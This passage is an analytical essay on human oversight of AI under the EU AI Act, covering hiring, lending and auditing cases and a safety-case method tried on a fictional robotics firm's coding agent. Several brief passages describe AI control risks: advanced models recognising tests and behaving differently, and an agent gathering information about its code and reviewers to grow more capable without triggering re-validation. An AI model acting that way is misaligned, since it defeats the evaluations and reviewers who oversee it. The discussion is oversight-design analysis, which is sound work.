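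Most of these demands correspond to recognising, assessing or intervening. Article 14 doesn't mention prediction, but a manager can notice "unexpected" performance only if she expected something else, and if she understands a system's limitations, she can presumably name situations in which it is likely to fail. Read this way, the Act requires her to anticipate some failures. A looser reading requires only that she has read a list of limitations and can spot a strange ranking. The Act doesn't define "understand", and it qualifies all these demands with "as appropriate and proportionate". Speith and colleagues criticised the draft Act for appealing to "sufficient understanding" without accounting for how much the understanding needed varies with the person, the part of the system and the goal. The word "relevant" in the final text allows for this variation, but someone still has to decide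 what is relevant.

Article 14 also requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand it, but doesn't require anyone to test whether a particular overseer does. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require human involvement in some AI-driven decisions, though in less specific terms than the Act. European standards bodies were supposed to turn the Act's requirements into technical standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one, and by October 2026 had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard for what an overseer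 should understand.

The rules on instructions for use come closer to covering what Ben knows about the bank's model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the instructions must state the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, they must also describe the system's performance for particular groups. A provider that knew its loan model was weak on self-employed applicants would probably have to tell the bank. The Omnibus adds a similar duty. If one company turns another's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must pass on "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly ruled out such a conversion. Neither rule helps with failures that nobody has discovered. People also don't always use such warnings well, as the experiments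 with fake reviews and satellite images showed.

However, the Act doesn't rely mainly on users' knowledge. Its risk management rules list three kinds of measure: reducing risks through design as far as technically feasible, adding controls for the risks that remain, and giving deployers information and, where appropriate, training. An overseer's ability to anticipate failures matters most for risks that good design and automatic controls have missed.

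The literacy duty is the only one of the four that clearly applies today. The original version, which took effect in February 2025, required companies to aim for a "sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. The new version requires them to support the development of that literacy, but explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The Act defines AI literacy partly as "understanding", a term it again leaves undefined. A company could comply even if none of its managers could name a weakness of the hiring system.

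Article 86 entitles people like April to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Although most of the Act has applied since August 2026 and Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the postponed rules, April can't count on this right before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for high-risk hiring systems start then. Even an honest explanation might not meet her needs. The company could name her test score and experience as the main elements, and her gender could still have had a smaller influence that was enough to keep her from getting an interview.

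### Testing the person who decides on deployment

Managers who decide whether to deploy a powerful AI system must do so before it can cause harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check whether they understand enough to make this decision for "frontier" systems, the most capable general-purpose ones.

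Engineers in safety-critical industries often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues worry that this is no longer so, because companies are in a hurry and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through. They therefore want to examine the decision-maker as well as the document. That person has to understand four things:

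- the safety justification, meaning the claims, arguments and evidence;
- the system in its context, including the people and equipment around it;
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong;
- the framing, or why this is the decision to make and not some alternative.

A person could pass on the first three and still fail on the framing, because they had carefully answered the wrong question.

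The researchers tried the method on RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the experts and the decision-maker. They devised tests of five capabilities for each of the four things to understand, though a few tests were still missing at the end.

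| Capability | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Reason | With the safety case closed, work out how faulty code could lead to injuries |
| Explain | Describe the risks on one page for a production-line operator |
| Predict | Say which safety claims would weaken after a change that an expert has kept secret, such as halving the capacity for human review |
| Challenge | Find errors that an expert has planted in an analysis |
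| Revise | Say what evidence would reverse the recommendation |

To predict failures, the decision-maker has to know which safeguards the argument depends on and what would happen if one of them changed, which is different from predicting an AI system's outputs. In the table's example, an expert judges the answer, so a person could pass by sharing the expert's mistakes. In a better test, the person writes forecasts, with confidence levels, of what will happen when testers try to defeat the safeguards, and the forecasts are then checked against the results.

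The decision-maker also keeps a written record of what they don't understand. For each entry, they note how well they understand it and whether their decision depends on understanding it. One team member had little idea how Gemini works inside, but judged that the decision didn't depend on knowing this. Another didn't understand at all how the team had arrived at its target probability of 1 in 10,000, and the decision did depend on understanding that. When a decision depends on something a person doesn't understand, they must learn it, defer to someone else and justify doing so, or not decide.

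Deference is unavoidable in a large organisation. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify trust in such a chain. One of their tests is to ask what the decision-maker would do on learning that the technical team hadn't understood an accepted risk either.

The researchers devised these tests but never gave them to anyone, so nobody knows whether real managers could pass or whether those who passed would make better decisions. They suspect that prediction will be particularly important, but have no results yet to support this. The written record did expose gaps in the understanding of people who had worked on the safety case. One member claimed to understand the safety justification well enough to approve more investment, but was not ready to decide under the method's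 own rule. The same person's record listed three gaps, all of which mattered to the decision, and two of them could be closed only by tests the person had not taken.

### Arguments about who needs to predict

The best reason to require failure anticipation is that some people have to act before they can see an error. Let d be the time a person takes to notice an error once it is visible, r the time they take to correct it, and h the time until it does harm. Error detection is enough only if

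d + r < h.

A hiring manager who has a day before the invitations go out can take ten minutes to notice a strange ranking and five to correct it. But if a lorry is two and a half seconds away, a driver who needs two seconds to realise that the car won't brake for it and one second to brake will be too late. Anticipating the failure makes d much shorter.

Having time to correct an error doesn't help if the person never sees it. A manager who rejects a strong candidate will probably never see that candidate's work, so she could use the system for years without discovering the mistake. The need to predict failures therefore applies to slow decisions as well as fast ones, but only when the person can't see or correct the error in time and nobody else will.

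Speith and colleagues report that Krishnan argued in 2020 that terms such as "explainability" and "understanding" are too vague to be useful. She would pursue goals such as fairness directly instead of starting from understanding. On this view, if a hiring system treats women unfairly, the company should measure the disparity and remove it, whether or not anyone can explain the rankings. The weak link between understanding and decisions in experiments supports her position.

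Speith and colleagues reply that studying abilities is efficient because different goals often require the same ones. They add that even if a system is fair, someone has to be able to find that out. This reply is convincing in the case of April and Sam, who both want to know whether the system is fair, but finding out may take only good statistics. Krishnan's argument is therefore strong against demands that everyone understand a model's inner workings. It is weaker when the goal is for a person to stop a machine in time, because the person's ability to anticipate failures helps achieve that goal.

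Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued in 2019 that tested accuracy can justify using a system in medicine without an explanation of how it works. Doctors have long used treatments that worked in trials although nobody knew why. In *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, a report on a discussion in Singapore, Chen (2024) similarly notes that doctors prescribed aspirin correctly without fully understanding its mechanism, but adds that patients still need to know the dosage and precautions. Precautions help people anticipate failures by telling them when a treatment is likely to do harm. The comparison with medicine is therefore stronger support for using a system without knowing how it works than for using it without knowing when it is likely to fail.

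The bank's model is right about 90 of 100 applicants overall, but about only four of the 12 who are self-employed. It makes two errors among the other 88, an accuracy of about 98%. A bank that relied on the overall figure would mistreat most self-employed applicants. If it tested the groups separately and approved the model only for applicants who aren't self-employed, the loan officers could follow it without anticipating its failures, because the people who set the limits would already have anticipated them. London's position allows for this, since he also wanted to restrict systems to the tasks for which people had tested them.

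The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took a different view in the same year. She rejects black-box models for high-stakes decisions because it is hard to tell whether they decide fairly. She recommends models that people can read, such as short lists of rules, and argues that developers with enough time and skill can build them for most problems. Speith and colleagues interpret this as a demand for designing, the hardest of their six abilities.

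Rudin's critics argue that readable models are often less accurate, and Chen warns that a strict requirement could keep the most powerful models out of high-risk uses. Suppose a black-box model diagnoses 95 patients in 100 correctly and a readable one 90. To match the black box, doctors would have to correct at least five of the readable model's ten errors without introducing new ones. The experiments on apartment prices give little reason to expect this from busy users, because participants who could see the model's weights were no better at correcting it. Developers and auditors would probably benefit more from Rudin's proposal, since they have more time to read a model before anyone uses it. The proposal offers little help with chatbots, because nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

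People may need to understand a system for reasons besides catching its mistakes. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) argues that even if AI checked its own work more reliably than people could, people would still have to choose goals, weigh trade-offs and answer for consequences. According to the paper, accountability requires understanding that fits the person's responsibility, along with access to evidence, authority to decide and a chance to respond. A manager who can predict every bad ranking but has no power to change one can't fairly be blamed for it. The paper's cases are hypothetical, so they don't show that its approach works in practice.

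### The applicant and the auditor

Speith and colleagues use two of April's goals to work out which abilities she needs. To find out whether the company treated her fairly, she has to assess whether her gender affected the ranking. To do better next time, she has to intervene, for example by learning a skill that the system rewards and adding it to her application. If the reasons she receives don't make sense on their own, the hiring manager may also have to explain why the company considers them appropriate.

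April doesn't usually need to anticipate failures, because she can challenge a decision after it is made. She knows her own qualifications, so if they are excellent and she is rejected, she can suspect an error. But a rejection caused by a garbled résumé looks like any other, and by the time she receives it, she can no longer send a plainer version. The company could solve this by showing applicants what the software extracted from their résumés and letting them correct it, without teaching them anything about the software.

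A second check by a person is another substitute. The AI Act will require one for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for purposes such as policing and border control. The checks need to be separate because two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors for unrelated reasons will both miss only 4%. If both trust the system in the same cases, 20% still get through. A reviewer of April's application should therefore judge it before seeing her rank.

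An appeal helps only while the company can still change the outcome, so April would have to appeal before somebody else gets the job. The company could also use the system only to recommend people for interview, never to reject them. This works if the company can interview everyone who looks promising. If it has only ten interview places, recommending ten people amounts to rejecting the rest.

Sam, the auditor, has to predict how the system will behave in general, but he doesn't need to predict any single ranking. Speith and colleagues explain that he must assess the system's statistical properties and predict that its outputs will continue to meet the chosen standard of fairness.

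Suppose the standard is that the system should recommend women and men at the same rate. Sam examines 400 applications from each group and finds that the system recommended 20% of the women and 22% of the men. The margin of error on this two-point difference is about 5.6 points, so he can't tell whether there is a small bias or none. To reduce the margin to one point, he would need about 12,700 applications from each group. The Act will require providers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them, but a smaller company won't receive that many applications in six months.

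Sam's forecast also assumes that the system and the applicants stay much the same. He can reduce the need for long-range prediction by repeating his measurements regularly and after every update. Under RobotCorp's stricter plan, its coding agent loses permission to add code whenever its configuration changes, until someone has validated the new version. The team pointed out that the agent could still become more capable without triggering a new check, because it could gather information about the code and its human reviewers while its configuration stayed the same.

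Repeated measurement is least useful for small groups. If ten blind people apply each year, Sam can learn almost nothing about bias from their results. He needs to anticipate how the system might fail them, for instance by penalising the employment gaps that are common among disabled people. He can then test for this with pairs of invented applications that differ only in such a gap. His audit will probably miss any kind of failure he doesn't think of.

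### The developer and the deployer

A developer who has to repair the system needs to find the cause of a failure. To fix unfair rankings, for example, the developer has to know which part of the system to change. The Act also requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, so they can't just wait for customers to report problems.

Testing allows developers to detect many failures before release without having predicted them, but it is a poor substitute when failures are rare. If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a given level, the developer needs enough successful tests to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about

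n = 3/p.

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests also have to resemble real use, which is becoming harder to ensure because advanced models may recognise a test and behave differently.

When there are too many possible tests to run them all, knowing what causes a system's behavior can help a developer choose which ones to run. For example, a developer who knows that a program reads résumés line by line can predict that it will mix up the text in two-column résumés, and needs only a few examples to confirm it.

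Developers can sometimes contain a failure without knowing its cause. They might send every two-column résumé to a person, or withdraw the system. Sending résumés to a person works only if the software can recognise the troublesome cases and the cause has no other effects. If the same cause also makes the software garble tables, a filter for two-column résumés will miss single-column ones that contain tables.

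The deployer must decide whether to use the system before knowing how it will behave in use. Making the decision reversible reduces how much the deployer needs to predict. Barrett and colleagues found this out when they couldn't justify RobotCorp's original plan to use the coding agent throughout the company. They limited the agent to product development and changed the decision to one about whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence. If the chief executive makes the wrong decision, the company loses money, but no robot injures anyone. A hiring company could similarly run the system alongside its old procedure for a few months and compare the results before acting on any of the system's rankings.

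The RobotCorp team also noticed that reversibility has limits. Once faulty code is inside robots that customers are using, switching off the coding agent doesn't remove it. The company would have to find and recall the affected robots, and the team wasn't sure this would work on a large scale. A deployer in that position has to predict failures before the first shipment or add safeguards that work whatever the failure is.

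### The person supervising a system while it acts

Speith and colleagues give no example of someone supervising a machine in real time, but their method extends easily to this case. A technician watching a robot beside an assembly line has to notice when it behaves wrongly and intervene before it hurts someone. If that can happen faster than the technician can react, the technician has to know beforehand which situations are dangerous. It may be enough to know that the robot loses track of people who kneel, and to stop it before anyone kneels, without predicting its every movement.

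AI agents that work on computers can create the same problem. One unresolved objection to RobotCorp's safety case is that an agent might act faster than its human overseers can respond. The team was also unsure how carefully overseers under pressure to work quickly would check code.

A stop button, which the Act lists among the means of oversight, is useful only if stopping is safe. A car in the fast lane can't safely stop where it is. Most robot arms can, though stopping one may be dangerous if it is holding something heavy above a person. In such cases, the supervisor has to act earlier, while there is still a safe way to stop.

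RobotCorp's design depends less on the supervisor. The robots and their workspaces have physical safeguards that are meant to limit harm whatever is wrong with the code. For example, a cap on a robot's speed works equally well against programming mistakes and sabotage. Barrett's team used this idea to deal with failures it couldn't list in advance. Such safeguards are probably the best substitute for predicting failures when people have little time, because they work even if nobody recognises the failure.

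Safeguards still have to be independent of what they protect against. If the coding agent also wrote the software that limits the robots' speed, the same fault could disable both. RobotCorp's plan therefore bars the safety team from using the agent. But an employee might break this ban without anyone noticing, a new risk that the team recorded as unresolved.

Using a system only in conditions where it works well has a similar weakness, because someone or something has to recognise in time that the conditions have changed. A manufacturer that can't rely on the car or the driver to recognise fog could disable driver assistance on roads and at times of day when fog is likely. That would prevent some crashes, but drivers would also lose the system on many clear mornings.
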